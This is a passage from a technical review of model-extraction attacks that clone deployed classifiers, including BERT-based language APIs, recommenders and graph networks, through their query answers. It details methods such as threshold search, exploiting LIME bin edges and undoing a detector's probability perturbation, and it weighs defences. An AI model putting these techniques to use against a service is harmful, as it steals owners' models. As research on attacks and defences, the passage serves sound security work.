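Tasumi and colleagues also tested TEMPEST on MNIST to see how it performs with more classes. Although the attacker knew the range of every pixel and had statistics for each one, the clone reached only 10.06% accuracy with 1,500 queries, which is no better than guessing, and 35.40% with 37,500.

The authors attribute the attack's poor performance on images to the number of classes and to how poorly feature statistics describe images. Each pixel's mean and variance are calculated across all ten digits, and TEMPEST draws each pixel separately, so its images don't contain recognisable strokes. Roberts and colleagues had already found that adding correlation between neighbouring pixels greatly improved noise attacks on MNIST. Tabular data with many related features may cause the same difficulty, even when the attacker knows every feature's range.

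The figures for PRADA in the same experiment are inconsistent. The accuracies of the clone and the victim limit the clone's fidelity, so each clone's accuracy and fidelity together limit how accurate the victim can be.

| Queries | PRADA with real samples: accuracy, fidelity | Possible victim accuracy | PRADA without real samples: accuracy, fidelity | Possible victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
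| 300 | 33.49%, 33.91% | at most 99.6% | 10.32%, 10.42% | at most 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 41.44%, 72.80% | at most 68.6% | 50.39%, 13.23% | at most 62.8% |
| 7,500 | 78.48%, 89.82% | 68.3% to 88.7% | 52.79%, 17.86% | at most 65.1% |
| 37,500 | 82.38%, 95.83% | 78.2% to 86.5% | 54.77%, 24.88% | at most 70.1% |

With 37,500 queries, the results with real samples imply a victim accuracy of at least 78.2%, but those without real samples imply at most 70.1%, so no single victim fits both. The results with real samples also contradict each other, because those for 1,500 queries imply an accuracy of at most 68.6%. Both versions of the paper print the same figures, so any error predates the English version. Different victims or test sets could also explain the conflict.

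The PRADA attack was much weaker in the later test than in the original ones. Juuti and colleagues attacked MNIST victims that averaged 98% accuracy and reached 82.9% agreement with only 100 real images. In the later test, fidelity was 33.91% after 300 queries. The two papers used different networks and measured agreement slightly differently, but the gap is large. TEMPEST's own MNIST figures are consistent with each other, so the finding that it performs poorly on MNIST does not depend on the PRADA results.

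### Later tabular experiments

No replication of the TEMPEST experiments appears to have been published, and later studies of tabular attacks have not isolated the effect of an unknown range. *TabKD* compares data-free attacks on standardised features without varying what the attacker knows about the scale, while Magara and colleagues give the attacker real records.

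## Where missing feature ranges can be found, and whether hiding them protects a model

An attacker without published statistics can look for a feature's range in the service's documentation, a few real records, the explanations that some services return with their predictions, and the predictions themselves. In one set of experiments, 17 real records were as useful for placing queries as statistics computed from the victim model's whole training set. Hiding the range therefore does little to stop an attacker who has even a small amount of suitable data.

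### What the service tells its customers

Customers of a prediction service need to know what inputs to send. Tramèr and colleagues found that services told users which features a model took and their types, and that BigML also gave the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the victim's own training data. TEMPEST's attacker has to look up such statistics elsewhere, and they may describe a different population.

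An input form can also reveal a feature's range. A field marked "glucose (mg/dL)" gives the unit, and if the form rejects impossible values, anyone can find the limits by trying a few numbers. If it accepts 100 and rejects 1,024, ten more tries, each halving the gap, locate the upper limit to within one unit.

An attacker may know the ranges of familiar quantities from general knowledge. In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) assume that the attacker knows each feature's type and its lower and upper bounds, and give the example of pH, which runs from 0 to 14. Such bounds can be much wider than the range of the real data. If the soils in a crop classifier's training set had a pH between 4 and 9, a uniform draw from 0 to 14 would put 64% of queries outside that range.

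Some services also let customers leave features blank in a query. An attacker who can't guess a plausible insulin level could omit it and study the other features first. This keeps an unrealistic insulin value from distorting the result of every query, though it doesn't show how the victim model uses insulin.

### Learning the range from the victim's answers

Some services prepare raw inputs themselves before passing them to the model, and an attacker may not know how. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the service's responses carry information about both the preparation and the model, so an attacker can work out the preparation first and then copy the model. Amazon only partly documented its processing, and they note that their attacks on its service indirectly leaked summary statistics about the private training set.

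Their set-up still assumes limits on the inputs. It defines a continuous feature as one that takes values between two bounds, a and b, and one of their measures of success compares the victim and clone on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. The set-up therefore defines which inputs are valid, even though the attacker may not know what the service does with them.

For some models, an attacker could search for the useful values without knowing a feature's range. Suppose a decision tree checks whether glucose is above 127. The attacker sends 1, 2, 4 and so on, keeping everything else fixed, and the model's output changes between 64 and 128. Six more queries, each halving the gap, find the cut-off, for a total of 14. For a feature with very small values, the attacker searches downwards in the same way, through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

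This search fails if the tree uses glucose only for patients with a high body-mass index and the attacker has fixed that index at 0, because every glucose value then gives the same output. With a neural network, the output can keep changing even when the input is far outside its realistic range, so a change does not show that the attacker has found that range.

Tramèr and colleagues copied whole decision trees on BigML, using the confidence value to identify which path a query had taken through the tree. Their copies of two trees matched the originals on every tested input, after 1,150 and 4,013 queries. But BigML supplied the range of each feature, so these results do not show that the attack works without known ranges.

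### What an explanation adds

Several large cloud services can return an explanation with each prediction. One common tool, LIME, makes altered copies of a record, has the model classify them, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. It lists the most influential features, each with a weight and an interval, such as "glucose between 99 and 140". The ends of these intervals are bin edges, which divide a feature's range into bins. Another tool, SHAP, scores each feature's contribution to the prediction but gives no interval.

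Oksuz and colleagues' Autolycus attack uses these explanations to choose queries. It starts from at least one sample record, changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, and sends the altered records to the victim model. When the explanations come from LIME, it can also place the new values just beyond the bin edges. Oksuz and colleagues report that Autolycus needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks to reach comparable accuracy on simple models such as decision trees and logistic regressions.

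An explanation of this kind shows an attacker which features matter and where in each feature's range to query. Magara and colleagues tested these two kinds of information separately. They used six tabular datasets and five types of victim model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained victims on ten different splits of the data.

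On average, the top-ranked features gave no higher fidelity than randomly chosen ones. Fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random choice (95% interval from 1.77 lower to 1.35 higher), and 0.64 points lower with LIME's (2.53 lower to 1.18 higher). Individual results varied widely. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression.

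The bin edges helped much more. Magara and colleagues compared queries placed one unit beyond LIME's edges with queries placed one unit either side of the record's current value. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average (95% interval 2.70 to 11.14). On the crop dataset, which has seven continuous features and 17 classes, the gain ranged from 15 to 41 points. On pendigits, which describes handwritten digits with 16 numbers, fidelity rose by 8 to 19 points for three of the five victims. Edges make little sense for categorical features such as mushroom colour, because the numbers that stand for the categories are in an arbitrary order.

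Part of the gain may come from learning each feature's scale from the bin edges. One unit is a large step for pH but a tiny one for a rainfall of 200 millimetres. An attacker who takes one-unit steps from a few starting records would hardly explore rainfall, whereas one who follows the bin edges would cover its main range whatever the unit. A fairer control would have scaled each step to the feature's spread, but Magara and colleagues tried scaled steps only in attacks that already used bin edges. In those attacks, scaling improved Autolycus by 1.45 points on average, with an interval from −3.77 to 4.91.

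### Replacing the service's bin edges with a few records

By default, LIME places its bin edges at the quartiles of a background dataset supplied by the model's owner. Quartiles are the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the records fall. The edges depend on the patients or soils in that dataset, not on the classifier, so anyone with similar records can estimate them.

Magara and colleagues compared two sources of edges on the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped. One attacker used edges computed from the victim's training data, and another used edges computed from a separate tenth of the dataset. The edges from the separate data did slightly better, by 0.71 points on average, although the interval just includes zero. The differences ranged from 3.4 points in favour of the separate data to 1.1 points in favour of the victim's data.

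They then computed the edges from only the records the attack started with. The table shows how many percentage points of fidelity the edges added in five of the combinations.

| Dataset and victim | Service's edges | 1 record per class | 2 per class | 5 per class | Separate tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 40.9 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
| Crop, decision tree | 38.0 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 36.8 |
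| Crop, nearest neighbours | 15.2 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Pendigits, logistic regression | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| Breast cancer, naive Bayes | 11.2 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

One record per class means 17 records for crop, 10 for pendigits and two for breast cancer. The breast-cancer figures are rough because the test set had 85 records, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by 1.18 points.

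So few records are enough because even a small sample gives a fairly accurate median. For a normally distributed feature, the median of n random records has a typical error of about 1.25σ/√n, which is 0.3 standard deviations for 17 records. In the earlier invented example, where glucose had a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, that error is about 9 mg/dL, while queries from 0 to 1 were about 120 mg/dL away from the average patient.

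The attacker's records may also come from only some of the classes. Magara and colleagues tested a severe case, with records from only 6 of the 17 crops and 4 of the 10 digits. Fidelity was higher with the service's edges than with the attacker's in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. The attacker's own edges still raised fidelity by 20.4 points compared with using none.

Missing classes did far more harm by limiting the starting records than by changing the edges. In the severe case, the drop was 1.3 points when only the edges came from the restricted records, 20.2 points when only the starting records were restricted, and 26.7 points when both were. A few classes were enough to show the scale of each feature, but not what the other classes looked like.

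LIME can also choose its edges using the model's labels by fitting a small decision tree to each feature. An attacker can imitate this with the victim's answers to the starting records. With two records per class, the results were within 3.7 points of those obtained with the service's edges. Recomputing the quartiles from the attack's own queries worked less well, because those queries cluster near the borders between classes and no longer represent the data.

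### The full CUTPURSE attack

CUTPURSE uses the attacker's own bin edges and no explanations. It first creates up to 15 varied records by mixing or altering the starting ones, discarding any that differ too much from the starting records. It then searches between pairs of starting records that the victim puts in different classes, halving the gap eight times to get close to the border. The remaining queries change randomly chosen features of existing records, placing each continuous value just above or below an edge.

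The table gives the fidelity of the clones for several victims. The budget was 1,000 queries, except for breast cancer, where it was 100.

| Dataset and victim | Service's ranking, no edges | Autolycus with service's edges | Attacker's edges, random features | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 39.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 91.6% |
| Crop, decision tree | 39.7% | 77.6% | 77.9% | 89.9% |
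| Pendigits, logistic regression | 48.9% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 86.1% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 81.3% | 79.5% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Nursery, nearest neighbours | 80.5% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| Mean of all 30 combinations | 69.6% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 80.1% |

On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat the attack without edges by 16.3 points. The attacker's own edges and random choice of features accounted for 10.5 of those points, and the two added search methods for the rest. CUTPURSE also beat Autolycus by about 7 points, partly because it used scaled steps. When both attacks used the same kind of step, the lead was 4.0 to 5.5 points. CUTPURSE did worse than Autolycus on the two purely categorical datasets, including nursery. It can also lose at very small query budgets, because it uses up to 55 of its first 100 queries on the two search methods.

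Every version of the attack used at least one real record per class, so none was data-free. Each version also received probabilities from the victim and trained a clone of the same type. The full attack also used the separate tenth of the dataset to set its edges. The experiments show how easily an attacker can replace the service's edges, but because no version withheld the scale altogether, they do not measure how badly an attack would do without any information about the range. Magara and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to neural networks or to data with very many features.

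### Attacks that assume standardised features

TabKD uses no real records, but it assumes a known scale because every feature was standardised. The clone first trains on queries drawn uniformly at random from a range the paper does not state. The method then divides each feature into eight bins, chosen so that the victim's outputs vary little within a bin and differ between bins.

A generator then produces records that cover combinations of bins. With 14 features there are 91 pairs of features, and each pair has 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, which gives 5,824 in all. Each record falls into one combination for every pair, so it covers 91 at once. Training rewards the generator for spreading its records evenly over these combinations, by maximising the average entropy

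(1/91) Σ H(Pᵢⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of records in each combination for features i and j, and H is largest when all the shares are equal. It also rewards records on which victim and clone disagree, as DFME does with images.

*TabKD* reports the highest fidelity in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and victim, compared with five other methods, including TabExtractor (Jin, Yin and Tang, 2025). According to *TabKD*, TabExtractor also generates artificial records, using entropy to guide them, and does not need gradients from the victim, so it can attack tree-based models. With a neural-network victim, TabExtractor's clone agreed with the victim on 76.8% of the Adult test records, against 91.0% for TabKD. On breast cancer the figures were 85.1% and 95.6%.

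The TabExtractor results come from a reimplementation, because no official code had been released. The comparison also used standardised features throughout, so it did not test how either method performs on raw values in unknown units.

*TabKD* does test whether the position of the bins matters within a known range. It replaced the learned bins with eight bins of equal width across each feature:

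| Victim | Adult, learned bins | Adult, equal-width bins | Mushroom, learned bins | Mushroom, equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92.00% | 87.00% | 96.50% | 96.00% |
| XGBoost (many small trees combined) | 81.13% | 42.00% | 83.50% | 83.30% |
| Random forest | 84.41% | 58.90% | 91.08% | 91.00% |
| TabTransformer (a neural network for tables) | 86.1% | 33.0% | 85.2% | 87.4% |

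Skewed features could explain some of the loss on Adult. Its capital-gains feature is zero for more than 90% of people but can reach $99,999. Equal-width bins would each cover about $12,500, so nearly everyone would fall into the lowest bin, and the generator would mostly produce gains that hardly anyone has. Learned bins can put an edge wherever the victim's prediction changes. Equal-width bins do little harm on Mushroom because all its features are categorical.

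The two lowest scores suggest that something else also went wrong. Adult has two classes, so a clone that agrees with its victim 33% of the time does worse than random guessing, and much worse than a clone that always predicts the lower income. Equal-width bins may have made the training unstable, or led the clone to predict a high income for most people. The results are good evidence that placement can matter within a known range, but the effect is probably smaller than the 39-point gap for XGBoost.

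### Knowing the range is not knowing the data

Real data usually fill only a small part of the space within the feature ranges. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that extraction attacks implicitly depend on the attacker's ability to sample from the victim's data distribution.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs, x and y, and separates two classes with the line y = αx. Real inputs have x between 20 and 80, but the attacker can query anywhere from 0 to 100 and does not know where the real region starts or ends. If the whole border is one straight line, two points are enough to find α, even if both lie outside the real region. If the border takes a different direction at each end, the attacker needs at least six points to estimate five parameters. With two more changes of direction at each end, the attacker needs at least ten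 points to estimate nine parameters. The border inside the real region is the same in all three cases, but the attacker doesn't know where that region is.

Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the real region of a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that rate, 20 million random queries, the size of DFME's budget, would include about two realistic pictures. DFME nevertheless produces a good clone, so the victim's outputs on unrealistic images must contain a lot of information about its outputs on real ones.

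To test this dependence, Shafran and colleagues built victim models that gave genuine answers when the original classifier was confident and consistent, and false ones otherwise. Clone accuracy fell, most of all for attackers with few real images. Attackers with real data relied much less on artificial queries. With 10% of the victim's CIFAR-10 training set and no other queries, a clone reached 79.21% accuracy, and with 50% it reached 92.09%, compared with 95.54% for the victim. Training on the true labels worked about as well as training on the victim's answers.

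An attacker with no tabular data lacks both the range of each feature and the distribution of the data, and these are separate obstacles. Documentation may give the range of every feature but not the relationships between features. A few real records help with both obstacles.

### Can an owner keep the scale secret?

An owner can keep the scaling constants secret only if the service standardises raw inputs itself. Customers still need to know the name and unit of each feature, and an attacker can use these to look up typical values.

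Hiding the bin edges in explanations makes them less useful to honest users. A doctor learns less from "glucose raised the risk" than from "glucose above 140 raised the risk". Hiding the edges does hinder an attack that relies on them, as Autolycus did on the crop data, but an attacker with a few similar records can do without them.

Hiding feature ranges probably works best for unfamiliar features, such as an internal risk score that no other organisation calculates. An attacker could not look up the range in a textbook and might find no comparable records. But a paying customer with real inputs to classify already has the records that CUTPURSE needs.

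### Defences that look for unusual queries

MAZE and DFME produce only valid pixel values, so a check on the range would let all their queries through. Some defences therefore look at the content of a query. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, use a large image network to turn each picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, and measure its distance from the training pictures of each class:

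d = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list for the query, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. If the query is too far from every class, the service treats it as suspicious and gives a random answer to a set share of such queries.

The same formula shows how a record can be in range but unlike real data. Suppose tumour radius and area are standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. A tumour 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has d = 2.4. A tumour 1.5 above average on radius and 1.5 below on area has d = 45, although neither value is unusual by itself. TEMPEST would often produce records like the second.

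MisGUIDE gave random answers to about 70% of suspicious queries, which reduced the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 clone from 88.4% to 22.5% and that of DisGUIDE's hard-label clone from 87.5% to 27.3%. The service's accuracy for honest users fell from 95.5% to 91.8%. An older defence that gave misleading answers to every suspicious query reduced the clones' accuracy further, but it also lowered accuracy for honest users to 77.2%.

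*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks queries for traces of artificial generation. Image generators enlarge small patterns into full pictures, which leaves faint irregularities. The service uses three detectors to find them, each trained on pictures from a different kind of generator, and flags a query if any detector does. Once a user has sent 50,000 queries, the service cuts them off if more than half were flagged. By then, DFME would have used 0.25% of its query budget of 20 million.

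Under this defence, clones from seven data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 reached only 10.6% to 14.9% accuracy. The best detector found 94.9% of the attack images on average and wrongly flagged 4.1% of real ones. Honest users kept the full 95.54% accuracy, because the service adds the same constant to every probability for a flagged query and rescales them to sum to 1, which preserves their order. With ten classes and a constant of 0.5, a top probability of 0.91 becomes 0.235, and each of the other nine, at 0.01, becomes 0.085.

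An attacker may be able to reverse this change. No altered probability can fall below 0.5/6 = 0.083, so someone who notices this minimum can work out the constant and recover the original values. Yang and colleagues tested the change by itself against existing attacks, which don't try to reverse it. DFME's clone still reached 53.5%, so most of the protection comes from detecting the queries and blocking the user.

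MisGUIDE and Model-Guardian would probably treat real photographs of the wrong subject differently. MisGUIDE's distance measure separates CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 ones very well, so a CIFAR-10 service using it would flag most CIFAR-100 pictures. Model-Guardian's detectors check for signs that a picture is artificial, so they are not designed to stop attacks that use real photographs, such as the one Truong and colleagues made with CIFAR-100.

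Neither Model-Guardian nor MisGUIDE has a tested equivalent for tables. Model-Guardian's method does not transfer because typed or measured values carry no traces of image generation. A distance measure like MisGUIDE's could work on patient records, and might catch many of the combinations of values that TEMPEST or a generator produces. But it would also flag real patients with rare conditions, and a medical service can't give those patients random diagnoses to mislead an attacker.

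## Text, recommendation, graph and object-detection models

Pixels and blood-sugar readings are measurements, so an attacker has to know their scale before sending them. Text classifiers take words from a fixed list and recommenders take items from a catalogue, so the attacker needs the list instead of a range. Attackers with such a list have copied both kinds of model without the victim's data, but they usually also needed some idea of how the words or items occur together.

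### Copying language models with random words

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked four models built on BERT, a language network that Google had trained on large amounts of text and released publicly. A developer adapts BERT to a task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network further on examples. The attacked models used the 24-layer version, and the clones started from the same public release.

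The first victim (SST2) classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. To write a query, the attacker chose a random sentence length from Wikipedia articles, then drew that many words at random from the 10,000 most common words in those articles. One query read "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", which the victim classified as positive with 99.45% confidence. A second attack used real Wikipedia text for comparison.

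The other three victims each took two pieces of text as input. The MNLI model classified whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The SQuAD model picked out the words in a paragraph that answer a question, and the BoolQ model answered yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. Each attack sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one.

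| Task | Queries | Victim | Clone from random words | Clone from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% |

Krishna and colleagues estimated from Google's prices that the SST2 attack would cost about $62 and the MNLI attack about $388. Real text helped most when the attacker could make few queries. With a tenth of the SST2 query budget, the clone reached 75.9% with random words and 89.6% with Wikipedia sentences.

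BoolQ was much harder. Always giving the most common answer scores 62.1%, so even the clone trained on Wikipedia text had learned little. Fifty times as many queries raised its accuracy to 72.7%.

When the victim returned only hard labels instead of probabilities, the accuracy of the Wikipedia-trained MNLI clone fell only slightly, from 77.8% to 77.1%. Unlike MAZE and DFME, this attack does not estimate the victim's gradient.

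### Which prior knowledge mattered

Krishna and colleagues also varied the words in the MNLI queries and how they paired the two sentences. These tests show how much each kind of knowledge helps the attacker, whereas the image experiments do not show how much knowing the pixel range helps.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random words from the victim's training vocabulary | other random words | 54.6% |
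| Random words from the victim's training vocabulary | the same words, shuffled | 66.6% |
| Random words from the victim's training vocabulary | a copy with three words changed | 78.1% |
| Random words from Wikipedia's commonest 10,000 | a copy with three words changed | 76.3% |
| Real Wikipedia sentence | another real sentence | 52.0% |
| Real Wikipedia sentence | a copy with three words changed | 76.0% |

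Replacing the victim's vocabulary with a public word list lowered the copied model's score by less than two points, while pairing the sentences badly lowered it by more than 20. Nonsense sentences in the right format worked better than real English in the wrong format. The victim almost always labeled two unrelated sentences "neutral" or "contradiction", and it usually labeled a sentence and its shuffled copy "implies". Copying a sentence and changing three words produced a more even mix of labels. The noise attacks on image classifiers had a similar problem with classes that the victim rarely predicted.

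Word frequencies mattered too. On SQuAD, a clone trained on paragraphs of random words scored an F1 of 80.7 when common words appeared more often, as they do on Wikipedia, and 72.6 when every word from the same vocabulary was equally likely. The random words therefore still carried some information from real text, and a strict definition of "data-free" might exclude attacks that use them.

The clone's own knowledge of English mattered at least as much. Krishna and colleagues tried QANet, a small question-answering network, without pretraining. It reached an F1 score of 70.3 when it learned from the victim's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 43.2 with random words. Starting it with GloVe, a public set of numerical word representations, raised these scores to 79.5 and 55.9.

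Pretraining may give a clone information about which words are similar, as pixel values do for images by themselves. A grey level of 200 is close to 201, so a network can apply what it learns about one to the other. A bare word list doesn't show that "awful" is close in meaning to "dreadful", so a clone without pretraining has to learn this from the victim's outputs.

A victim model's answers to nonsense queries can be unreliable. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed. The overlap between their answers averaged 90.4 on real test questions and 41.2 on random-word ones. Clones learned more from queries on which the five victims agreed. When equally good victims disagree, the answer probably depends partly on chance during training. DisGUIDE, by contrast, favours images on which two clones disagree.

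A query made entirely of valid words can still be easy to recognise as fake. Another victim model, trained on SQuAD 2.0, in which a third of the questions have no answer, marked 97.2% of the random-word queries as unanswerable. The resulting clone scored 26.6 on answerable questions, against 82.1 for the victim. Krishna and colleagues note that an attacker could notice the refusals and discard most of them.

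### Recommenders and their catalogues

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) copied three such models, NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, on datasets of films, Steam video games and Amazon beauty products. The attacker knew the full list of items and the type of network, but had no user histories and did not know which items were popular. For each query, the victim model returned a ranked list of 100 items without scores.

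The simplest queries were random sequences of items. A second method used the victim model's recommendations to build sequences. The attacker sent one random item, added an item from the recommendations to the sequence, and sent the longer sequence back. Repeating this produced histories that looked more like those of real users.

The clone gives every item a score, and training pushes those scores into the victim's order. The loss is

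L = 1/(k − 1) Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + 1/k Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂)

where k is the length of the list, sᵢ is the clone's score for the victim's i-th item, and nᵢ is its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. With λ₁ = 0.5, scores of 2.0 and 1.8 for the first two items add a penalty of 1.8 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.3 to the first sum. The penalty disappears once the first item leads by 0.5. The second sum does the same for listed items against random ones.

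The table shows how much the top ten items of the victim and clone overlap after 5,000 sequences, averaged over the three victims. The third column is based on the assumption that every random sequence had the full length of 200 items for films and 50 for the others.

| Dataset | Items | Appearances of each item in random queries | Overlap, random queries | Overlap, victim-guided queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
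| Films | 3,416 | 293 | 54% | 67% |
| Games | 13,046 | 19 | 56% | 70% |
| Beauty products | 54,542 | 5 | 26% | 36% |

Two random top-ten lists from the film catalogue would overlap by about 0.3%, so all these clones matched their victims far better than chance. When ranking each user's real next item against 100 random ones, the clones put it in the top ten about 95% as often as the victims did. Random queries were good enough for this test, but victim-guided ones usually produced a closer copy. One exception was NARM on beauty products, where the overlap was 51% with random queries and 43% with guided ones.

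Yue and colleagues attribute the weaker results on beauty products to sparse data, since most users had chosen very few of the items. As they filtered out more rare items and inactive users, the overlap with SASRec rose from 65% to 79%. But filtering also leaves the attacker fewer items to learn about, so the experiment can't show whether denser data or the smaller catalogue caused the rise.

The budget of 5,000 queries also understates how much output the attacker can receive. Yue and colleagues count a whole sequence as one query, although the victim returns a new list after each item. On the film data, the attacker could therefore receive up to a million lists. If a service charged for each list, the attack could cost up to 200 times as much as the stated budget suggests.

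Unlike a diagnosis, a recommender's output contains valid inputs. An attacker who knew only one item could collect others from the recommendations, but would not find items that the victim model never recommends. Yue and colleagues gave the attacker the full catalogue, so they did not test this.

However, discrete items have a disadvantage for the attacker. MAZE estimates a slope by changing each pixel very slightly, but there is nothing between item 25 and item 26, and their numbers are only labels. Yue and colleagues conclude that such image attacks can't be applied directly to sequences of items. Another difficulty, according to *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, is that clones can overfit the generated data.

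### Graphs with features between −1 and 1

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced StealGNN, an attack that generates both the features and the links. The attacker gets the number of features from the victim's specification and receives only hard labels. The generator ends in a tanh, as in DFME, so every generated feature lies between −1 and 1.

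In one version, the attacker links two nodes if their features point in similar enough directions. In another, the generator learns the links directly. Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of training the generator: estimating the victim's gradients, using the clone's gradients, and rewarding the generator when two clones disagree. The results below for GCN victims, a common type, come from combining the disagreement method with learned links. The random graphs came from the same kind of generator, untrained.

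| Dataset | Classes | Victim | Clone from random graphs | Clone from trained generator | Clone from real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 80.6% | 69.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 76.8% | 62.8% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| A-Computers | 10 | 80.6% | 51.1% | 70.2% | 79.5% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 40 | 66.8% | 49.7% | 62.9% | 63.5% |

Fidelity ranged from 81% on OGB-Arxiv to 95% on Pubmed. The stated budget was 100 queries, but each query used at least one graph of 250 nodes, so the attacker received at least 25,000 labels. The total may have been higher, because each query covered five updates of the clone, which could have required several graphs.

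Training the generator improved accuracy by 11 to 19 points with the same limits on the features. The attack succeeded even though those limits allowed negative values. In the standard version of Cora, a feature is 1 if a paper contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't, so no real paper has a negative value.

Another experiment gives indirect evidence that the scale did little harm here. Zhuang and colleagues gave the attacker either the real features or the real links and generated the rest. On A-Computers, a product graph, the clone reached 72.4% with real features and 74.5% with real links. If the victim was the same GCN as in the table, real features added only two points, and they should have added far more if the scale of the generated features had been badly wrong.

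The links may be the main difficulty on A-Computers, where an average product has about 37 neighbours, compared with four for an average paper in Cora. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which compares attacks on graph networks, also found product graphs difficult for one data-free method. It attributes this to the method's dependence on graph statistics and to gaps in what the generated queries covered. On most datasets, though, data-free attacks were competitive with attacks that used real data.

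These results may not carry over to graphs with raw measurements. Zhuang and colleagues mention fraud detection at a bank as a realistic target. If the node features included account balances in dollars, a generator limited to −1 to 1 would produce only balances between −$1 and $1. The attack would have the same problem as one on unscaled patient records, unless the service expected normalised features.

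### Object detectors

An object detector finds objects in a picture and gives the coordinates of a box around each one. *Data-Free Model Extraction Attacks in the Context of Object Detection* (2023) extends generator-based attacks to these coordinates. It reports significant results with a reasonable number of queries, and identifies the choice of loss function and the generator's design as key to success. The loss has to change because box coordinates are numerical values rather than classes.

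An object detector also takes a picture as input, so the attacker can rely on the usual pixel scale. The box coordinates it returns have a scale too, since a detector might give the left edge of a box as pixel 160 or as 0.25 of the picture's width. An unknown coordinate scale causes much less trouble than an unknown input range because the attacker can see the scale in the detector's outputs.

*MEAOD* (2023) attacked object detectors with real pictures instead. Its clones reached over 70% of the victim's accuracy even when the two had different architectures. It found that good query pictures mattered more than knowing the victim's architecture.

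### Finite lists and continuous units

The table compares the main attack on each kind of model.

| Model | Victims | Queries | In place of the pixel range | Other prior knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | four BERT-based models | 9,427 to 392,702 random-word texts | public word list | task format, word frequencies, pretrained BERT | 87–97% of the victim's score on three tasks, failure on one |
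| Recommendation | three recommenders, each on three datasets | 5,000 victim-guided sequences | full list of items | type of network | 57% average overlap in the top ten |
| Graphs | GCN on four datasets | 100 queries with 250-node graphs | assumed interval of −1 to 1 | number of features | 87–101% of the victim's accuracy |
| Object detection | model that predicts boxes | generated pictures | none needed, as the pixel scale still applies | form of the box coordinates | significant results reported |

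An attacker who has the full list of 3,416 films knows every valid value, and one who is missing ten films can still use the rest. But assuming the wrong unit for a numeric feature affects every value of that feature, and an attacker can't try every possibility because there is no limit to the units or ranges a designer could choose.

An attacker who knows every symbol still faces an enormous number of combinations. With 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, and hardly any of them are English sentences. Pretraining helped the text attacks with this, and the victim's own recommendations helped the attacks on recommenders.

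The measurement standard for a continuous input, more than the type of data, determines whether its range is known. Sound files in the common 16-bit format store whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so an attacker knows the limits, much as with pixels. A factory vibration sensor, however, may report in any unit its maker chose, so an attacker may not know its range.

Medical images also vary in how easily an attacker can guess their range of values. Computed tomography (CT) uses a fixed scale on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000, so an attacker can look up plausible values. In ordinary magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), brightness has no standard unit and depends on the scanner and its settings. If a service accepted raw MRI values, an attacker would have as much trouble guessing their range as with a blood test, even though the input would be an image.
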